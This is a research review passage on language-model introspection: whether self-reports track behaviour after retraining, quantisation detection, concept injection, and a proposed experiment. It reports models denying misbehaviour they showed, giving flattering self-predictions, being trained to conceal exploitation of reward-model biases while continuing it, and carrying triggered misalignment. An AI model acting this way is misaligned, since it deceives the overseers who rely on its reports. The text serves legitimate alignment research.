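model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If r were 0.90 and c were 0.95, the share would be about 0.10. For exam accuracy it was only about 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard, so poor self-prediction there means little.

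The share was about 0.97 for an evaluation in which the model plays an airline's customer service agent and a user presses it to break the rules. In this evaluation and another based on the same conversations, models' predictions about themselves beat their predictions about agents in general by 0.20. This may be a sign of self-knowledge, but it is a weak one, because each correlation covers only seven situations and other models' predictions about themselves did about as well or better.

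Frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones. The difference was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest advantage is still possible.

All of these are ordinary released models without a planted habit. The risk-seeking models started to call themselves bold after training on risky choices, so their self-descriptions can't be purely generic. A model probably starts with a generic self-description, which narrow fine-tuning can sometimes shift. A removal experiment should first check for that shift. If the model's report was the same before and after it learned the behaviour, there is no shift to retain, so the retained share is undefined and we learn nothing from the report persisting after removal.

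### The flattering first person

The one consistent effect of the word "you" was to make models' predictions more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves, so the effect isn't just a tendency to predict low numbers.

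Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results. A flattering answer is not always less accurate. On the test of cheating for points, models' predictions about themselves were on average 2 points too low, while their predictions about agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, the typical error was 25 points when models were asked about themselves and 27 when they were asked about agents in general. Asking about other agents removes most of the understatement but doesn't make the predicted rates more accurate.

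The PropensityBench evaluation puts an agent under pressure and offers it a forbidden tool that works as well as the permitted one. Given only a description, the models denied for every situation that they would use the forbidden tool, though most of them did use it in some. If someone trained such a model to stop using the tool, the same denial would become correct.

Denial also depended on how bad the behaviour sounded. One Gemini model predicted that, on average, it would choose the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time. When told that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, it predicted 0%. Retraining could have a similar effect if it teaches a model that a behaviour is bad. The model would then report the behaviour less, whether or not it had stopped.

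### Training on the model's own record

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing itself accurately, so Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach this directly. They fine-tuned four models, each on its own measured answers to yes/no questions about its behaviour and preferences. The models learned to predict how often they would answer yes to questions of a given kind. The researchers scored them on how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. This gap varies between models far more than the plain rate of agreement does.

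The table gives the correlations on 40 kinds of question that the training left out. The last column is the average change in the gap itself.

| Model | Before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
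| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Training made all four models better at predicting their own behaviour, but it also changed that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say that the tuned Llama model partly describes the model it was before tuning. But its predictions fit its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, according to their published figures. Only Qwen's predictions are clearly out of date. Four models are too few to show which pattern is typical, but the results suggest that a description learned from old behaviour need not keep matching that behaviour.

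The improvement carried over only partly to other behaviours. On a test of demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But training had also made Gemma's behaviour more typical, so the correlation between its behaviour and the average of other models rose by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may reflect self-knowledge. The other three models gained less, and there was no consistent gain in predicting exam accuracy or sycophancy.

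Training models to predict single answers, as Binder and colleagues did, had even less effect on general self-reports. Llama's accuracy on single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the correlation for its self-reported rates went from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes its answer to a prompt while processing that prompt, so training only has to connect the answer to the report. A tendency across many situations may not be represented while the model processes a single prompt. If so, training could only teach the model to memorise the tendency.

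They offer this as a hypothesis, and it may not apply to habits that come from narrow fine-tuning. The adapter in the Gemma risk experiments added nearly the same vector to every token, so the model could in principle use that vector whenever it describes itself.

### Compressed models that don't report the compression

A change that affects nearly everything a model computes might seem easier to report than a habit. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, tested this with quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely. In the simplest method, a group of weights shares a step size s, and each weight w becomes

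s · round(w/s)

A weight has 256 possible values at 8 bits but only 16 at 4 bits. Two other methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to compress the weights with less effect on the model.

Izawa and colleagues quantised four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, compressing their weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4. They asked each version whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantised and how many bits its weights used. The 8-bit versions answered much like the originals. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B called itself quantised more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the answers varied widely between compression methods. The researchers think the changes came from general damage to the models' performance. Showing a model some of its own writing before asking did not consistently improve its answers.

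The activations did contain the information. A linear classifier, which just takes a weighted sum of the activations, could distinguish the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions almost perfectly from the first compressed layer onwards. Its accuracy was just below 40% when it used generated text instead, compared with 33% for guessing.

This contrast is not very surprising. The classifier learns from labelled examples, and a fixed change to the weights probably shifts the activations fairly consistently, but the rest of the network hasn't been trained to interpret that shift. Researchers who find traces of a behaviour after removing it therefore can't assume that the model's self-report uses those traces.

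### Why trained detection failed on new methods

Izawa and colleagues then used a method based on introspection adapters. They attached one LoRA adapter to the 16-bit original and to its 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ versions, and trained it to state the number of bits. The prompts were identical across versions, so the answer had to come from the effect of the weights. The adapter learned to answer perfectly, including on new wordings of the question.

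The adapter failed on models compressed in other ways. With it attached, 8-bit models made with AWQ or simple rounding always answered "16-bit". Even with GPTQ, accuracy fell sharply when the number of weights sharing a step size changed from 128 to 64 or 256. Training the adapter on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem.

Each compression method changes the same weights by different amounts, so it leaves a different pattern in the activations. The adapter only had to match a few patterns to three labels, and its training didn't reward finding what compressed models have in common. An 8-bit model made by another method probably resembles the 16-bit original more than it resembles the 8-bit model in the training set, which would explain why the answer was always "16-bit".

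Izawa and colleagues conclude that quantisation has no universal trace. Their results support the weaker claim that the adapter didn't learn one, since a shared trace could exist but be harder to use than the patterns specific to each method. Training a linear classifier on some quantisation methods and testing it on others would check for a shared trace more directly.

Like the introspection adapters, this one produced false reports. When asked whether they were abnormal or quantised, rather than how many bits they used, the uncompressed original models answered yes more often than before.

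The title refers to a condition in which patients with brain damage don't recognise their own impairments. Izawa and colleagues present this as a functional analogy and point out that the causes differ, since the patients' self-monitoring has been damaged, while language models probably never developed any for compression. Watching themselves on video can help some patients recognise an impairment, but reading their own text did not help the models. The researchers also caution that a model could detect compression accurately without being aware of it.

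### Questions that do track behaviour

Personality questionnaires cover very general tendencies. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave them to 12 chat models and then measured the models' risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Qwen3-235B was the only model clearly above chance, with 82% of all its links, significant or not, in the expected direction.

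This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems. A model could describe itself accurately even if its traits and behaviours were not linked the way people's are. The researchers also varied only the temperature, default system prompt and random seed for each model. These changes may barely affect how it behaves, which would leave few differences in behaviour for its self-reports to reflect.

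In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, much of the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models more specific questions about their attitudes and intentions towards a particular task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. The models then did the task in the same conversation. Across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, their answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with their behaviour, which is similar to results for people. The most predictive personality traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on these tasks. The use of broad traits may therefore partly explain why changing a model's self-description in the steering experiments did not change its card choices.

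But a model that has just stated an intention can read its own answer and follow it. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questions and the task into separate conversations. The table uses the attitude questions for honesty and the intention questions for the other tasks.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
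| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared. The models still described themselves fairly consistently, but their behaviour in one conversation did not predict their behaviour in the other. Their stated intentions had apparently worked like an instruction. If an experimenter asks a retrained model about its behaviour and then tests it in the same conversation, the question itself could make the model's behaviour match its description.

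Self-descriptions of honesty matched behaviour much better. For implicit bias, the link was strong but reversed, so the more firmly a model said it would avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its associations were. An observer could use that answer to predict the model's behaviour, but only by assuming the opposite of what the model said.

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-report and behaviour when all the tasks were combined. Kocielnik and colleagues think the links that remain when the two are measured in separate conversations come from a common cause in the model's training. Self-reports would then help predict behaviour without showing introspective access. The paired conversations also used the same temperature and system prompt, which could be another common cause.

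Giving the models characters to play usually made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but no additional model began to behave as it said it would. Han and colleagues had found much the same when they told models to be agreeable. The models rated themselves as far more agreeable, but the instruction had little consistent effect on their sycophancy.

The questions whose answers best track behaviour are therefore about a particular task, such as what the model intends to do next or how it handles confidence in its answers. Asking for a comparison can also help. *Strangers to Themselves* found a correlation with behaviour of 0.22 when it asked which of two situations would make the model more likely to misbehave, and 0.04 when it asked how often the model would misbehave. The risk-seeking models correctly answered "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" even though it doesn't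 mention a task. This suggests that narrow fine-tuning can change a general self-description in a way that a new temperature or an assigned character does not.

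## What could explain a surviving report, and what each explanation implies

Suppose a risk-seeking model stops gambling after retraining but still calls itself risk-seeking. The existing experiments suggest six explanations. Some would mean that the report is still true or never depended on the model's state, while one would be evidence of introspective access. The explanations also predict different results from further interventions on the model.

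### The removal was incomplete

The model may still have the behaviour, and the researchers' tests may have missed it. Vaugrante and colleagues' mini code model appeared to keep its self-description after retraining, but it also kept half of its added harmfulness. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat seemed harmless until a cue in the prompt triggered harmful behaviour. A report of harmfulness from either model would therefore be accurate.

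This explanation is hard to rule out because someone can always claim that an untested prompt would bring the behaviour back. Its plausibility also depends on the size of the remnant. When the ordinary chat came after the insecure code instead, the same cue produced misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time. If a numerical self-rating had kept 80% of its trained shift, a remnant this small would be an unlikely cause. It could more easily explain a surviving yes/no answer.

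If removal was incomplete, a wider search should find prompts that bring the behaviour back, and retraining on those prompts should also weaken the report. The model should also relearn the behaviour faster than a copy that never had it.

### The report is a stored fact

Training may have taught the model a statement about itself that it can repeat without examining itself, much as it can name the capital of France. Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who correctly says that he judges how common things are by how easily examples come to mind. He says this because he read in a psychology book that people generally do it, not because he noticed himself doing it.

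The clearest case is the Llama model that learned about reward-model biases from invented documents. It still talked about the biases readily without the adapter that taught it to exploit them. But the documents had supplied that description, whereas nobody gave the risk-seeking models a description of themselves. In Gemma, a vector trained only on choices between A and B was enough to change how the model described itself. Such training doesn't reward a model for storing a description, so any stored description would have to be a by-product.

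A stored fact may also affect behaviour. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of this. A stored "I take risks" could similarly make a retrained model gamble in situations that the retraining didn't cover, which would make the report partly true again.

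If the report is a stored fact, changing the state that produces the choices should not affect it. Training on documents that describe the model as cautious should change the report, even if the choices stay the same. The model should also do poorly on questions that the stored fact doesn't answer, such as what guaranteed sum it would accept instead of a 50% chance of $100. As Morris and Plunkett point out, training can't store a fact for every situation.

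### The report follows from a persona

Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the model behaves. They call this account the persona selection model. To predict what a training example will teach, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. For two possible characters, one can write this as

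new odds of reckless = old odds × P(answer | reckless) / P(answer | cautious)

In a hypothetical case, a reckless character takes the risky option 90% of the time and a cautious one 30% of the time. Each risky example triples the odds that the Assistant is reckless.

A reckless character would gamble and call itself reckless, so it could describe itself correctly without consulting any internal state. Weckauff and colleagues make this point about harmful models that call themselves misaligned. A character can also report a goal that the model never learned. Marks, Lindsey and Olah started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they think the model's training is extremely unlikely to have encouraged it.

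However, the same arithmetic suggests that a persona should not easily survive retraining. The reckless character makes a safe choice 10% of the time and the cautious one 70%, so each safe example divides the odds of recklessness by 7. The self-description could survive if the retraining examples also fit another character, such as a reckless person who has learned to avoid lotteries. This is more likely if the retraining covers only one kind of gamble.

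The account also does not easily explain Weckauff and colleagues' inverted-persona models, which behave badly but identify with an aligned system. Weckauff and colleagues note that the account does not predict how coherent a new persona will be. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains, or whether the underlying network has any agency of its own.

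If a persona produces the surviving report, changing the persona should change both the report and traits that neither round of training covered. For the risk-seeking model, those traits could include the preferences about careers and media that Cocola measured. For a harmful model, an obvious feature to change is the "toxic persona" feature, which Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found most strongly controls emergent misalignment. In both cases the report would depend on an internal state, but that state would determine a whole character and not just the behaviour the report describes.

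### The description would fit any model

*Strangers to Themselves* found that models' predictions about themselves matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own. A description such as "I weigh risks carefully" would survive the removal of a gambling habit because the habit never produced the description.

This explanation can't account for a description that changed when the model learned the habit and stayed changed after retraining. But the wording of a question can produce such a change by accident. If researchers tell a model that someone fine-tuned it on lotteries and ask which way the training pushed it, any model might guess "towards risk".

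An untrained copy and a different model should then answer the same questions the same way. This test takes little effort, so researchers should run it before intervening on the network.

### Reporting has a mechanism of its own

Whether a model reports a habit may depend on something separate from the habit. Concealment training nearly eliminated the replicated Llama model's admissions, but the model exploited the biases as much as before. Introspection adapters produced more reports, some of them false.

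Experiments with concept injection show how such a mechanism can work. Lindsey told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. In some trials he added a vector for a particular word. To compute it, he took the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to notice one.

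In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They found features they call gates, which push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injected vector activates many weak features in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates.

Resetting the gates to their normal values during an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection made the model report one up to 25.1% of the time. So changing the part of the network that controls the answer can make a model report a state that isn't there.

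Macar and colleagues also ablated the direction that controls refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts and that this suppresses some true reports. But removing the suppression also makes an individual report less reliable. If half the trials contain an injection, the chance that a "yes" is correct after the ablation is

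63.8 / (63.8 + 7.3) = 0.90

Before the ablation, every "yes" they recorded was correct.

Other experiments found signs of suppression. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually deny an injection in their written answers, although their logits show that they have detected it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that when models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the late layers suppressed it.

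Suppression seems to affect claims about consciousness too. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus and then asked whether it was conscious. Suppressing features linked to deception and roleplay made it say yes nearly every time, while amplifying them made such claims much rarer. Nobody can check these claims independently, so suppressing these features may have made the model more honest or just more willing to say yes.

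The way researchers remove a behaviour could change this mechanism. Macar and colleagues trained an OLMo model further, either to imitate good answers or to prefer good answers to bad ones. After preference training, the model claimed an injection 14.4 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. After imitation training, it claimed an injection 13.5 points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. Two models could therefore lose the same behaviour through different training and differ in how well they report their states.

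These results explain missing reports better than surviving ones. A mechanism that switches between "yes" and "no" doesn't supply the words "risk-seeking", so the content of a surviving report would have to come from elsewhere. If this mechanism is responsible for the report, changing it should affect claims about many unrelated habits, including in models that never had those habits.

### A goal remains without its route to action

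Retraining may have stopped an inclination from affecting the model's choices without removing the inclination, so the model still reports it. The Gemma experiment with a trigger phrase makes this plausible, because later layers changed the effect of a constant vector without removing the vector.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model's account of an action can depend on an earlier internal state. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether the word was intentional. Normally, the model called it an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often called it intentional. Adding the vector only after the word did not have a similar effect.

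However, this experiment involves a single word, while a goal is a lasting disposition. No experiment described so far has shown that a model can keep a goal it no longer acts on, let alone report one.

If this explanation is right, weakening or strengthening the remaining state should do the same to the report. The model's choices should stay at their baseline in both cases, because the state is still blocked from affecting them.

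### Objections to concept injection

How plausible this last explanation is depends partly on whether models can detect changes in their own activations, which is disputed. One objection to the claim that they can is that injecting a vector makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and the model did not say "yes" more often.

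The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that counting answers can hide a bias toward "yes". In a hypothetical example, the bias adds 3 to the logit for "yes". If "yes" starts 1 logit behind "no", its probability rises from 27% to 88%. If it starts 10 behind, as it might for "Is the Earth flat?", its probability rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, and the answer stays "no".

The post therefore measured logits in 14 open models. On average, injection pushed answers to the detection question and the factual questions towards "yes" by almost the same amount (a difference of 0.013 logits, 95% confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163). But models varied widely, from 4.14 logits in favour of the detection question in one Qwen model to 2.83 against it in another. The post suggests that injection weakens whatever preference a model starts with. When the correct answer was "yes", injection often pushed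 models towards "no", although individual models' results were mixed.

Macar and colleagues have better evidence that something more specific is happening, at least in Gemma. Removing the features that most strongly promote "yes" made little difference to detection. They also took pairs of words that the model could detect and steered it from the first word towards the second, then from the second towards the first. If detection depended on movement along a single direction, the model could detect at most one of these changes, because they are exact opposites. It detected both for 23.3% of the pairs.

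Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 words on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. With injections at many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that they had. At one setting without this problem, Qwen still claimed 29% of the time that it could feel hands, and in 16.3% of its coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so it does seem to detect some injections rather than only showing a bias toward saying yes.

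The model appears to detect very little, though. Of the wrong words Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". *Introspection or entropy?* found that models asked about an injected thought of oceans were about as likely to say "yes" when the injected vector was for something unrelated as when it was for oceans. A model that gives a surviving report could therefore be correctly detecting that something is unusual and then describing it with a stock answer.

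Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models detect anything odd, whether in the activations or the prompt. They added trials in which they tampered with the prompt instead of the activations, and three open models could not reliably tell the two kinds of tampering apart.

They also argue that a report can depend on an internal state without being introspective. When a model labels a review as positive, the label depends on its activations, but nobody calls this introspection. For introspection, they would require a separate process whose input is a representation of another of the model's computations. This standard is stricter than introspective access, so a report that tracked a remaining goal could show access and still not count as introspection in their sense.

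### Predictions compared

The table shows how a further intervention could separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Further intervention | Predicted result | What survival would then show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete removal | Search for triggers and retrain on them | The behaviour reappears, then weakens together with the report | The report is still partly true |
| Stored fact | Train on documents that say the opposite | The report changes and the choices need not | The model repeats a fact without checking its state |
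| Persona | Change the persona feature | The report changes along with unrelated traits | The report depends on a general character |
| Generic description | Put the questions to an untrained copy and another model | All give the same answer | Nothing about this model |
| Separate reporting mechanism | Ablate the refusal direction | Claims about many habits change, even in clean models | The rate of reporting is a poor guide to the state |
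| Remaining goal | Weaken or strengthen the goal while its route to action is blocked | The report follows the goal and the choices stay at baseline | The model may have introspective access to the goal |

More than one explanation could be true at once. For example, the remaining goal might be part of a persona, or a stored fact might appear in the answer only when the reporting mechanism allows it.

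### What survival and disappearance can show

A surviving report is strong evidence against one kind of self-knowledge, in which a model describes its attitude to risk by simulating its own choices. Binder and colleagues suggest that models do this for single answers. If the report came from such a simulation, it should return to normal once the choices do.

But the source could still be inside the model. Suppose a goal G affects both the choice and the report:

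choice = a · G

report = b · G

If retraining sets a to 0, the choice no longer depends on the goal G, but the report still does. A surviving report could therefore come from access to G, but it can't be computed from the model's present choices.

If the report and the behaviour disappear together, as they largely did in Vaugrante and colleagues' full trivia model, this doesn't prove access either. Retraining could reduce G, or it could change the choices and the self-description separately. To tell these apart, researchers would need to change G directly, without further training.

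Accurate reports also don't reveal their source. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) asked three open models how they would answer if someone steered them towards joy, anger, fear or calm, then compared their replies with the answers of steered copies. When the prompt contained example answers for the wrong emotion, the replies moved towards that emotion. The score was

overlap with the wrong emotion's answer − overlap with the right emotion's answer

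For Llama, misleading examples raised the score from −0.012 to 0.114. The steered answer itself would score about −0.90, so the model's replies hardly matched the right emotion even without misleading examples. The model giving the reply was also not steered, so it had no steered state to report. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about introspection, but its method is useful because a report that depends on an internal state should not change much when only the examples in the prompt change.

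### The missing experiment

A good experiment would block a habit's effect on choices while leaving the suspected goal in place, then change the goal and see whether the self-report changes too. Gemma 3 12B would suit this experiment because a single vector at layer 22 can make it both make risky choices and call itself risk-seeking.

Changing the strength of the whole vector would not be enough, because the choices and the report could depend on separate parts of it. The experimenters should first find the direction c to which the choices are most sensitive, then split the vector into

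v = g + u

where g is the part along c and u is the rest. The suspected goal state is g. With a strength s, the activations at layer 22 become

x + s·g + u

Next, they would train an adapter R on the later layers to make the model choose as the original does. They should train it at several values of s between 0 and 1.5, because an adapter trained only at s = 1 might learn to cancel a push of that size and make the model too cautious at s = 0. The training should not include questions about the model itself.

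They would need several matched models:

| Model | What it contains | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No changes | Gives the baseline for choices and reports |
| Trained | v | Shows the self-report before removal |
| Blocked | v and R | Tests whether the report survives |
| Removal only | R | Shows whether R changes the report by itself |
| Random | R and a random vector as long as v | Shows the effect of any disturbance |
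| Documents | R and training on texts that call the model risk-seeking | Shows how a stored fact behaves |

A test of whether the habit has been removed should include choices about lotteries, card games, careers and other decisions, with and without the format of the training data. If the baseline rate of risky choices is 30%, 900 choices give a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the habit had raised the rate by 60 points, the margin on the share of the habit that remains would be about 0.05, ignoring uncertainty in the baseline. The removal would need to pass this test at every value of s.

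The experimenters should ask for self-reports in separate conversations, so that the model can't read its choices or follow an intention it has just stated. They should use numerical ratings or answer probabilities, and ask about present habits and past training separately. Some questions should use arbitrary codes, such as "answer K if you prefer risk and M if you prefer safety", with the codes swapped half the time. Otherwise, g might raise the rating just by making the word "risk" more likely. They should also repeat the questions with examples of cautious self-descriptions in the prompt, to see whether the report follows the examples or s.

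A second model would serve as an outside comparison. It would receive the training data and a record of the blocked model's choices, then estimate the blocked model's self-rating at each value of s. Since the choices are the same at every s, the second model should be unable to tell the values apart. If the blocked model's self-ratings rise with s, the information must come from inside it. Song and colleagues note that access to one neuron's value might not count as introspection because the state is too low-level. A direction that once controlled many kinds of choice is a better candidate for a goal, though it could still represent something simpler.

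The earlier two-dimensional example shows what the experiment could find. There, c was (1, 0), the report depended on d = (0.6, 0.8) and v was (3, 2), so g = (3, 0) and u = (0, 2). If R left the report's route intact, the trained change in the report would be

1.8s + 1.6

The report would rise from 1.6 at s = 0 to 3.4 at s = 1, while the choices stayed at baseline. If the report depended only on u, it would not change with s. It could still survive the removal, but it would not depend on the part of the vector that had driven the choices.

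A positive result would also require testing whether g represents a persona. If changing s also changed the model's taste in music or its political opinions, g would probably represent a broader character. If R blocked the report as well as the choices, a flat line would be ambiguous, so the experimenters should repeat the training with R on different layers.

### A worked update with invented numbers

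Bayes' rule shows how much each result should change our confidence. The probabilities below are invented. The calculation includes a seventh possibility, that the model works out its report from its current behaviour, because the report's survival is the main evidence against this. For simplicity, the calculation treats all seven as mutually exclusive.

The update multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the result under that explanation, then divides by the total. For the remaining goal, the starting probability is 0.10 and the chance of survival is 0.80. The total over all seven rows is 0.4675, so its new probability is

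0.10 × 0.80 / 0.4675 = 0.17

The second result is that the report follows s while the choices stay at baseline.

| Explanation | Start | Chance of survival | After survival | Chance that the report follows s | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current behaviour | 25% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Incomplete removal | 20% | 60% | 26% | 10% | 11% |
| Stored fact | 15% | 80% | 26% | 5% | 6% |
| Persona | 15% | 40% | 13% | 30% | 17% |
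| Generic description | 5% | 50% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Separate reporting mechanism | 10% | 50% | 11% | 15% | 7% |
| Remaining goal | 10% | 80% | 17% | 80% | 59% |

A surviving report nearly rules out the explanation that the model reads its current behaviour, but it raises the probability of a remaining goal only from 10% to 17%. Incomplete removal and a stored fact are both still more likely than a remaining goal. With the same numbers, if the report had disappeared along with the behaviour, the probability that the model reads its current behaviour would have risen from 25% to 45%.

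The intervention on g has a much larger effect, but the result depends heavily on how well the experiment can exclude a persona. If a persona had a 60% rather than a 30% chance of making the report follow s, the final probability of a remaining goal would fall from 59% to 51%, and the probability of a persona would rise from 17% to 29%.
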